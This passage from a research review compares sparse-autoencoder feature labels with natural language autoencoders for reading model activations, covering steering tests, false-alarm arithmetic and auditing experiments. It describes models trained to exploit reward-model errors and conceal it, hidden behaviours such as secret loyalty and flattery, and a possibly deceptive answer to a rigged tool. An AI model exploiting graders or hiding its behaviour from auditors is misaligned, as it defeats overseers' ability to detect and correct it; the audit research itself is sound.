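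They compared these labels with ordinary ones using a form of intervention scoring, which grades a label by how well it matches the text the model produces when the feature is steered. For each feature, the model continued prompts such as "I think" while they amplified the feature at four strengths. They did the same with two random features. A judge model then read the label and chose which of the three sets of text it described, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

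Labels from top-activating examples better predicted what activates a feature, while output-based labels better predicted what steering does. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. But steering scores remained modest, reaching only about 66% for features of the activation itself and 45–50% for features of the small network inside each layer. Output-based labels also can't easily describe anything that single tokens don't express, such as a feature for a word's position.

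Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 features, and for another 23 the output-based label was a more general version of the other label. For 23 more, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs could be more common among labels in general.

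Paulo and colleagues had also included an intervention score in their automated labelling pipeline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that in that work, several scores based on activating text correlated negatively with the intervention score. Arad and colleagues describe the correlation as weak, but even if it were zero, a high detection score would be no reason to expect a label to describe the feature's effect.

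### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They start from the same projection as VocabProj and keep the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token from the list that the model ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

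$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third this was reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. The "primary" feature scored 0.82 on input and almost zero on output, because steering with it promoted "school", which apparently isn't on its list. A feature that makes the model write "hair" had an input score of zero because the tokens that activate it most are different from the ones it promotes. A label could still accurately describe the tokens that activate it. The finding is therefore only that features active on a word seldom make the model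 write that same word.

The output score is still useful for choosing features to steer with. Arad and colleagues report that dropping low-scoring features made SAE steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. That figure compares their results with other researchers' published scores. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the features with the highest activation statistics is not the best selection method.

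The link between good labels and useful steering is weak for whole SAEs too. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They ranked the SAEs twice, by how well a judge could predict feature activity from the labels and by how well the features steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The association disappeared when they selected the features that changed the model's predictions most. These results are averages over many features, so they don't show how often an individual label misstates an effect.

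### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

Researchers who check a label by steering often try one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, combined several features, and compared the results with those from random directions. They used instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with public SAEs of about 32,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. They gave each model introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical requests, such as for a recipe, and looked for features much more active on the introspective answers.

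One Qwen feature got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples typically began with a statement that the model had no personal thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers per question at each strength. For scale, activations at this layer had an average length of about 1,577.

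| Strength $c$ | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by repetition detector | Vocabulary variety relative to unsteered | Answers free of recycled phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

If the feature produced disclaimers, adding it should have kept the disclaimer rate high, but the rate fell. At +500, the model often wrote as a philosopher contemplating "the nature of thought" instead. Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred.

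The disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% to 0% at +1000, but the text had broken down so badly that this is weak evidence against the label. The +500 result is more informative, though only 12 of its 96 answers were free of recycled phrasing. The change of voice is therefore real, but on Qwen it is coherent in only a minority of answers.

The text degraded much less on Gemma. Subtracting a similarly labelled feature at a strength of 200 made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, up from 5.6%, with almost no loss of variety. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as the clean version of the same finding, but it contradicts the label less directly. The disclaimer rate fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as we would expect from the label when the feature is subtracted. The answers that kept the disclaimer also used "we", so the new voice often accompanied the old one instead of replacing it. The label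 fell short because nothing in it suggested the shift to "we".

The label may also have been a poor summary of the Qwen examples. When two language models relabelled the feature from its four strongest examples, without knowing the purpose, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. A contemplative philosopher would have been much less surprising to someone with that label. The original label came from a small set of the model's own answers, and a broader corpus might have shown the second voice too.

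The study doesn't show how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance, using 12,000 outputs. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered text consisted of words separated by commas. It also missed the disclaimer feature, because it could only flag features whose typical words became rarer, and this feature's became more common. When steering was strong enough to change Qwen's style, the text was already repeating itself, so the screen had little chance of finding a coherent switch.

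Two of the three SAEs, those for Qwen and Gemma, came from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Their features may fit the instruction-trained models less well, and both changes of voice come from these two SAEs.

### Three features together

In the same study, three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted all three at that strength, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". They conclude that the model needs at least one of these directions to fill a text with sensible content, a role that none of the labels describes.

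An obvious alternative is that three directions simply disturb the model more than one. The sum of three unit vectors has a length that depends on the angles between them, and with the reported cosines it is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

Subtracting all three features at 500 therefore moves the activation by about 955, almost as far as one feature at 1,000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared this subtraction with 50 random directions at a strength of 1,000, which changed the activation's length and direction by nearly the same amount. A detector for invented codes flagged 7 of 72 outputs with the three features subtracted (9.7%) and 6 of 2,400 with random directions (0.25%). Most of those six were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the recipe prompt alone, the detector flagged 4 of 12 and 2 of 400, respectively.

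They also tried subtracting five other sets of three features that were active on ordinary text, matched for total length. None of the 360 outputs contained the codes, although many were damaged in other ways. So the codes depend on which features are subtracted, not just on how many are subtracted or how strongly.

The evidence that all three features are needed is weaker. Subtracting only the philosophy feature at a strength of 1,000 produced the codes in 1 of 90 outputs, and the uncertainty ranges for 1 of 90 and 7 of 72 slightly overlap. On Llama, subtracting one feature did about as much damage as subtracting three when the total strength was equal. Random directions did much less damage on Llama, so the difference between feature and random directions also holds for the one SAE trained on the instruction-trained model itself.

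### How steering misleads

Ronge and colleagues note that researchers often treat steering as a way to confirm labels, but they found its effects sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. The approximation $\Delta \ell_t \approx c\,g_t \cdot d$ holds only for small $c$. A large $c$ can push the activation to values that no ordinary text produces, and the model's output may then reveal little about what the feature normally does. This can happen even with a feature that steers well. Steering with the "hair" feature of Arad and colleagues produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair at a moderate strength, but at a high strength the model just repeated "hair".

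Automatic checks don't reliably catch damaged text. The repetition detector in the table flags an answer if it is very short, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a long run of one character. It flagged nothing at +500, where most answers repeated whole phrases. The variety measure, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words, did detect this.

Another common check measures how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model. It wrongly passed the comma-separated text and failed the disclaimer feature's contemplative answers, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. A researcher using either check alone could easily report broken text as a discovery about the feature.

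Steering with random directions also changes the output. At a strength of 1,000 on Qwen, random directions cut vocabulary variety by about a third, and the repetition detector flagged 8.5% of their outputs, compared with 4.2% for the three features together. Without this comparison, any change under strong steering might look like an effect of the feature. The researcher can use it to check whether a particular change, such as the invented codes, occurs with the feature but not with random directions of the same strength.

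Steering can also miss a real effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features that had already shown at least a small effect on the model's predictions. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of those at layer 20 and 46% of those at layer 36 didn't respond adequately at any tested strength. Subtracting a feature can also appear harmless because other features make up for it, which is how Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen explain why their three features seemed unimportant individually.

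### What a failed steering test leaves standing

The original labels describe when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. If "fixed lengths of time" accurately predicts when feature 4,112 is active, then the feature detects fixed lengths of time, and no steering result can refute that. A researcher who only wants to know whether the model's activations distinguish a ten-day course from an open-ended one can rely on the label without steering.

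The reply doesn't support claims about why the model wrote something or what would happen if someone removed the feature. Huang and colleagues argue that one successful causal test is strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure weakens the case only a little, because an untested task might still succeed. That seems right for claims about whether the model uses the feature, provided the failed tests were sensitive enough to detect an effect. Failures at only one layer and one strength should count for very little.

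Conversely, a successful steering test doesn't establish what activates a feature. The "hair" feature made the model write about hair, but someone who used it to search for passages about hair might not have found them.

When testing a claim about how the model uses a feature, it is usually better to keep the feature within its normal range. Researchers can switch it off on text where it is naturally active, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" feature, or replace its value with the one it has on another input, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons. Both tests keep the model close to a state it actually reaches. They can still miss a feature's role if other features compensate, so it makes sense to repeat them with related features also removed.

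### Features of the activations or of the model

Some researchers think that even a perfectly labelled feature may not be part of the model's computation. In a forum post, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that an SAE trained on one layer finds features of the activations, meaning patterns that help describe the vectors compactly. These may differ from the features of the model, meaning those that its later layers use.

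In one example, a small network with ten neurons approximates $x^2$, and its output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values. An SAE can't distinguish that direction from the nine perpendicular to it, because the difference is in the next set of weights. In a large model, many unused directions might still have top-activating examples that look meaningful, since they tend to be active during a particular calculation. A label could then predict a feature's activity well even though the model never uses that feature's direction.

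As another example, suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The sparsity penalty still favours one feature for each of the four combinations, for the same reason that it produces absorption. The label "blue square" would be accurate on any text, but the model has no separate concept of a blue square.

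Steering would probably not expose this error. If the feature's direction is the sum of a direction for blue and a direction for square, adding it would make the model mention blue squares, as expected from the label. The label would pass both an activation test and a steering test. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to already suspect that the feature has two parts, then separate them and show that the model responds to each one independently.

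Apollo Research suggests giving the method more information about the model, such as activations from several layers, gradients or the weights. One commenter replied that the examples are plausible warnings but don't make a single layer a bad place to start, because that layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction. The examples are mostly thought experiments, so they show that such errors are possible but not how often they occur. But Chanin and colleagues found absorption in real SAEs, and it is at least closely related to the blue square example.

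## How do the two errors compare when both tools examine the same model?

A decoder makes its errors while reading, and it may make a different error each time it reads the same activation. A person or a language model usually writes a feature's label before anyone runs the SAE on the text being studied, and a wrong label misleads researchers in the same way wherever the feature is active. Repeating a reading can therefore expose some decoder errors, but not a wrong label.

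### Where each error enters

Suppose a researcher reads the activation from the clinic sentence twenty times with each tool. The SAE gives feature 4,112 the same strength every time, and the database supplies the same label, "antibiotic prescriptions". All twenty results rest on a single interpretation of the feature, which the labelling model produced long before. The decoder samples its text, so it might write "an antibiotic" on one reading and "a course of treatment" on the next. If the answers vary, the researcher has a reason to doubt them.

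Correcting a feature label also has wider effects than correcting a decoder's claim. If someone relabels the feature "fixed lengths of time", the researcher can revise every earlier report that relied on the old label without running the model again. Deleting a confabulated claim corrects only that claim, and the decoder is just as likely to confabulate on the next activation. An SAE also has a fixed number of labels, so a research group could in principle test all of them before an audit. A decoder can write any number of sentences, so the group can test only a sample.

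| | Activation decoder | SAE feature label |
|---|---|---|
| When the error arises | At each reading | When someone writes the label |
| Whether it repeats | Only if the question, the text or the decoder's training prompts it | On every text where the feature is active |
| What can expose it | Replacing the activation, or repeated readings if the error is random | Held-out passages and hard negatives, or interventions for claims about effects |
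| What one correction fixes | One claim | Every report that used the label |

Some decoder errors are as consistent as a wrong feature label. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that implausible statements can still reconstruct activations well, so an NLA might mention amoxicillin whenever an activation encodes a short course of any medicine. Repeated readings would agree, and replacing the activation would change the answer, so neither check would reveal the error. The researcher could find it only by comparing the claim with something already known, such as an input text about ibuprofen.

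### Do SAEs have less capacity to hallucinate?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect SAEs to hallucinate less than decoders because an SAE does so little to the activation. Its arithmetic is too simple to complete a sentence about a Korean dynasty with the name of a king. Its output is also limited to concepts that have a feature in its dictionary. Blasi Núñez and colleagues count this limit as a weakness because the SAE can't express any other concept, but it also rules out invented quotations.

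Most sparse autoencoder feature labels also come from a language model. That model has less relevant information than a decoder, because it never receives the activation under examination or the text it came from. Heap and colleagues found that even random networks, which have learned nothing, can yield a convincing set of labels.

An SAE's report that "feature 4,112 had a strength of 3.1 on this token" leaves almost no room for hallucination, but the claim that "the model was representing antibiotics" depends on the feature's label, and there the SAE has no clear advantage over a decoder. Its practical advantage is that an auditor who distrusts a label can ignore it and read passages that activate the feature at different strengths. A decoder outputs only a sentence, with no equivalent record to check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't possible to tell which part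 of an activation led to an explanation.

They also point out that an SAE's simplicity may cause it to miss information that a model stores nonlinearly, which a decoder might be able to read. A decoder may miss information that the model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, although they call this concern speculative.

### False alarms in a thousand transcripts

In an invented audit, a decoder reads 1,000 transcripts to find those in which a model was concealing something from the user. There are 10 true cases. The decoder flags 80% of them and 5% of the other 990 transcripts, so the share of false flags is

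$$\frac{990 \times 0.05}{990 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 0.8} = \frac{49.5}{57.5} \approx 86\%$$

The auditor then keeps a flag only if several readings of the same transcript agree. If the errors are independent, the probability that three readings all flag a clean transcript is $0.05^3$, or about 1 in 8,000, compared with $0.8^3$, or about 51%, for a true case. False flags fall to about 2% of all flags.

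But half of the original false alarms might recur on every reading because something in the question or the text causes them. Three readings would then leave about 25 false alarms and 5 true flags, so about 83% of the remaining flags would be false. The table compares the results under the two assumptions.

| Agreeing readings required | True cases kept | False flags, independent errors | False flags, half recurring |
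|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 28% | 80% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2% | 83% |
| 5 | 3.3 | under 0.1% | 88% |

With recurring errors, a third reading makes the result worse. After two readings, nearly all the random false alarms are gone, and each further reading removes true cases while the recurring false alarms stay. This assumes that the decoder's misses are random. If it missed the same two true cases every time, the other eight would all survive, but about 76% of the flags would still be false after three readings.

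Recurring false alarms are a realistic worry. Both of the Claude Code transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA flagged for awareness of testing were conversations about designing tests, so a second reading would probably have flagged them again. Torrielli and colleagues found a more extreme case by running NLAs on every token of Tensor Trust, a collection of human-written attempts to hijack a model. A language model judged 68–86% of the explanations to be about the threat, with a lower rate inside the attack than outside it. The prompts told the model to protect an access code, and the judge accepted explanations that described a model simply obeying this instruction. The explanations may have been accurate, in which case the false alarms involved no confabulation.

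On a different collection of attacks, the judge accepted explanations from the same decoders 13 to 66 times more often inside the injected text than in the data around it. An auditor who had measured the false alarm rate on this second collection would have badly underestimated it on the first.

In a second version of the invented audit, one SAE feature labelled "concealing information" replaces the decoder. It is active on 8 of the 10 true cases and on 50 clean transcripts, because it actually responds to passwords and locked files. About 86% of the flags are again false, but rereading removes none of them because the auditor gets the same 58 flags every time.

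The label error is easier to discover by other means. An auditor who reads a handful of the flagged passages will notice that they all mention passwords, and correcting the label removes all 50 false alarms. The correction also weakens the case for the eight correct flags, since the feature was responding to passwords there too. The decoder's recurring false alarms could have dozens of different causes, so an auditor who found one might remove only one or two flags.

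### An audit of a model that exploits its graders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two tools by auditing a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which score responses during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

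The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the original experiment with this model. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. To win, it had to go beyond finding the target's odd habits and establish that the target had learned they were documented errors of reward models.

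The researchers trained both tools on generic text that did not include the invented documents. The tools read the same layer, just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text, including the invented documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
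| All training data | Higher win rate | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. Without training data, the agent failed in at least 85% of its attempts, even with the NLA. When it succeeded, it typically got the model to show one of its habits, ran the NLA across the response and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA mostly helped the agent connect a habit to its underlying cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

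The agent could also do worse with more data. With all the training data available, it expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. With only the pretraining text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

The SAE failed because it had no feature for the relevant concept. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found none for reward-model bias itself. In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not. This failure could have happened even if every label were correct, and better labels would not have prevented it. The audit is therefore evidence about the SAE's coverage, but it provides almost none about mislabelling. Training the SAE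 on the documents might have helped, but an auditor who had those documents could read them directly.

The grading rule may also have favoured the NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that the researchers had extended because an earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals. Under the extended rubric, an agent could win by finding internal evidence in which the target described its own behaviour as reward-model bias. An NLA explanation can provide such a description even if the activation did not contain the idea. The grading checked whether the agent reached the correct conclusion, without testing whether its evidence was sound.

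### Did the study come from the activation?

Some of the NLA's explanations named the Oxford study directly, even when the prompt only asked the model about its hidden goal. The study was missing from the NLA's training text, but its name could have come from the decoder's own weights rather than the activations, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built the NLA from a copy of the target model. As they acknowledge, those weights therefore contained everything the target had learned about the study.

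Li and colleagues used invented people to show that a decoder can report facts that it has learned but the target model has not. In this audit, both models had learned the same facts, so a correct answer could have come from either. An activation might have contained only the idea of a chatbot behaving oddly, and the decoder might have added the study because its weights strongly associate the two.

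Two tests would help separate these explanations. The first would feed activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never learned about the study, to the same decoder. The second would feed the original activations to a decoder built from the ordinary model.

| Decoder built from | Activations from the exploiting model | Activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting model | The audit as reported | Mentions of the study must come from the decoder |
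| Ordinary Haiku 3.5 | Mentions of the study must come from the activations | Mentions should be absent |

A negative result in the bottom left cell would be hard to interpret, because a decoder that has never encountered the study might be unable to name it. The decoder could still describe a known bias of reward models, which would have been enough to win the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not appear to have run either swap. They report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, so the second swap should be practical, although they didn't study this transfer carefully.

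Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, often included specific habits but never reward models. If the decoder's weights had supplied the study regardless of the input, we would expect it to appear at both layers, assuming both decoders started from the same model. The explanations therefore probably depended on the activations. But this doesn't show that the activations contained the study, since the earlier layer might have provided only a cue.

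Researchers have come closer to the right control with other models. Torrielli and colleagues used NLAs built from the original models, so the NLAs' weights contained no information about which secret word each fine-tuned copy had learned. The NLAs still named the right word far more often than the wrong ones. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also reused original NLAs on fine-tuned models, and found that the NLAs lost little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned models, except with the largest of the four models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also applied NLAs built from Qwen3-8B to secret-keeping versions of that model.

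So a decoder can detect information that fine-tuning added to a model, even if the decoder's own weights don't contain it. That makes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' interpretation plausible, but a secret word that affects every conversation is an easier case. A single fictional study in all of the model's training data may leave a much fainter trace, as the PersonaQA facts probably did.

How much the confound matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. The decoder's weights are good evidence that the target has learned about the study, because they began as a copy of the target's, but they are no evidence that the target was drawing on the study when it put chocolate in a recipe. The SAE did not start with a copy of the target's weights, so some of the NLA's advantage over it could come from knowledge in the copied weights instead of a better reading of the same activations.

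### When the tools agree

A second tool helps most when its errors have different causes from the first tool's. In the invented audit, suppose the auditor keeps only transcripts that both the decoder and the "concealing information" feature flag. If their errors are unrelated, the decoder will flag about 2.5 of the 50 clean transcripts on which the feature is active, and both tools will flag about 6.4 of the true cases. The share of flags that are false then falls to 28%. But if talk of passwords also triggers the decoder, causing it to flag half of those 50 transcripts, 80% of the shared flags are false.

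Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether SAE features supported their NLAs' explanations, and generally found strong agreement. They add that the agreement is hard to measure precisely, because NLA claims are often more specific than the concepts SAE features tend to capture. The same NLAs made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. An explanation can therefore be well supported by SAE features and still contain false details. For example, a feature for Korean history would support both the true claim that a text concerns the Joseon dynasty and the false claim that it names a particular king.

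The size of this effect depends on how broad the labels are. Suppose 50 features are active on a token, and each label has a 3% chance of seeming to support a false claim on the same subject. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one label supports the claim is

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$$

Even if the labels support 95% of true claims, they also support 78% of false ones, so support is only about $0.95/0.78 \approx 1.2$ times as likely for a true claim, and an auditor who began with even odds would become about 55% confident. A narrower label might have only a 0.1% chance of matching a false claim, in which case the labels together would support a false claim about 5% of the time. Even if they supported only half of the true claims, support would be about 10 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, and the auditor's confidence would rise to 91%. Narrow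 labels can therefore make agreement much more informative even when they miss many true claims.

A baseline would show how much of the agreement comes from the general subject alone. The researcher would compare each NLA claim with the features active on another text about the same subject, and check whether the support falls. If the features from any passage about Korean history support a claim about a Joseon king equally well, the match is not evidence that the claim names the right king.

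The two descriptions may also agree because language models wrote both. Anthropic's NLAs first learned from summaries written by Claude, and language models typically write SAE labels. If another language model decides whether a label supports a claim, all three models may share the same associations, such as linking a passage about a dynasty with a king. Two features can also have the same label but encode different things, so a match to the label doesn't always identify what was active.

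Disagreement between the two tools is no easier to interpret than agreement. When an NLA makes a claim that no SAE feature supports, the claim may be confabulated, or the SAE may lack a feature for the concept. In the audit of the model that exploited its graders, the SAE lacked a feature for the correct explanation, so an auditor who rejected every NLA claim without SAE support would have rejected that explanation too.

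### The rigged calculator

The tool-call case shows a more useful way to combine the two tools. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the rigged tool's 492. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

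The attribution graph broadly confirmed the NLA's account of the calculation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the earlier result had more influence. The NLA's account was therefore partly wrong, because it described the model as using its own answer and ignoring the tool's.

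This is much better evidence than finding a feature with a similar label. The graph estimates which features influenced the answer, while the NLA's explanations include no such estimate. The labels are also narrow enough to test, since a researcher can check whether a feature responds to 391 and 1,091 but not to 492. But none of this evidence bears on deception, so the NLA's remarks about it remain uncorroborated. Those remarks are also harder to interpret because the system prompt describes tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons.

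The graph uses gradients to estimate causal effects, and those estimates still need to be tested. Šekrst and Geld describe such a test from earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and a graph showed that a "Texas" feature had become active along the way. The researchers then suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is evidence that the Texas feature contributed to the original answer. The equivalent test here would suppress the features for numbers ending in 91 and check whether the model reports 492.

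### Other audits with both tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many auditing tools on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was correct.

For the SAE tool, the researchers collected the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 general prompts. A language model then removed positions where the features did not share a theme, on the assumption that these were probably noise. The researchers asked the activation oracle about each token five times.

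With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The SAE helped little on any type of model. The oracle did better, but only on some models. Among the five tools that use the target's internals, it was one of the two strongest on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had relatively weak training against confessing it. On those models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The agent succeeded most often, in 58% of runs, with a tool that used no internals and instead had a second language model write varied text for the target to continue.

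The researchers found that a tool could provide accurate evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool, and sometimes it could not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. It also had trouble distinguishing signal from noise, and we would expect confabulated claims and wrong labels to do the most harm there. The scoring can't measure that harm directly, because an agent with one correct guess and nine false ones scores the same as an agent whose ten guesses all describe the right behaviour.

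The filter for the SAE tool may have added to the problem. Features that share a theme may be more likely to have meaningful labels, but broad labels can easily share a theme even when they are wrong. The filter might also have rejected a position with one unusual, informative feature. Sheshadri and colleagues' results don't show how often either happened.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that these tools can mislead. Agents predicted whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript with an interpretability tool. On two target models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, agents predicted no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the transcript alone.

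The researchers repeated the Gemma test with three different agents on 1,294 claims. None of the tools helped any of the agents, and both the NLA and the SAE made Gemini 3.1 Pro perform significantly worse. With the SAE, Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.746, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same kinds of evidence but did not perform significantly worse, so the harm depended on how the agent used the evidence as well as on any errors in it.

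The lack of improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the tools were wrong. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs' ability to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a model's answer stopped improving early in training. Neither longer training nor changes to the method helped, probably because an activation contains little about what the model would have done with a different prompt. A capable agent may also infer from the transcript most of what a tool could add. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen3-8B at working out a writer's native language from an essay alone, which left less for an NLA to contribute.

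These audits report how often agents succeed with a whole tool, so they don't trace wrong conclusions to individual labels or confabulated claims. An experiment could do so by swapping some of an SAE's labels before giving it to an auditing agent, and by replacing the decoder's input with activations from unrelated transcripts in a matching share of cases. The increase in false conclusions would show how much damage each error does and whether the agent notices it.
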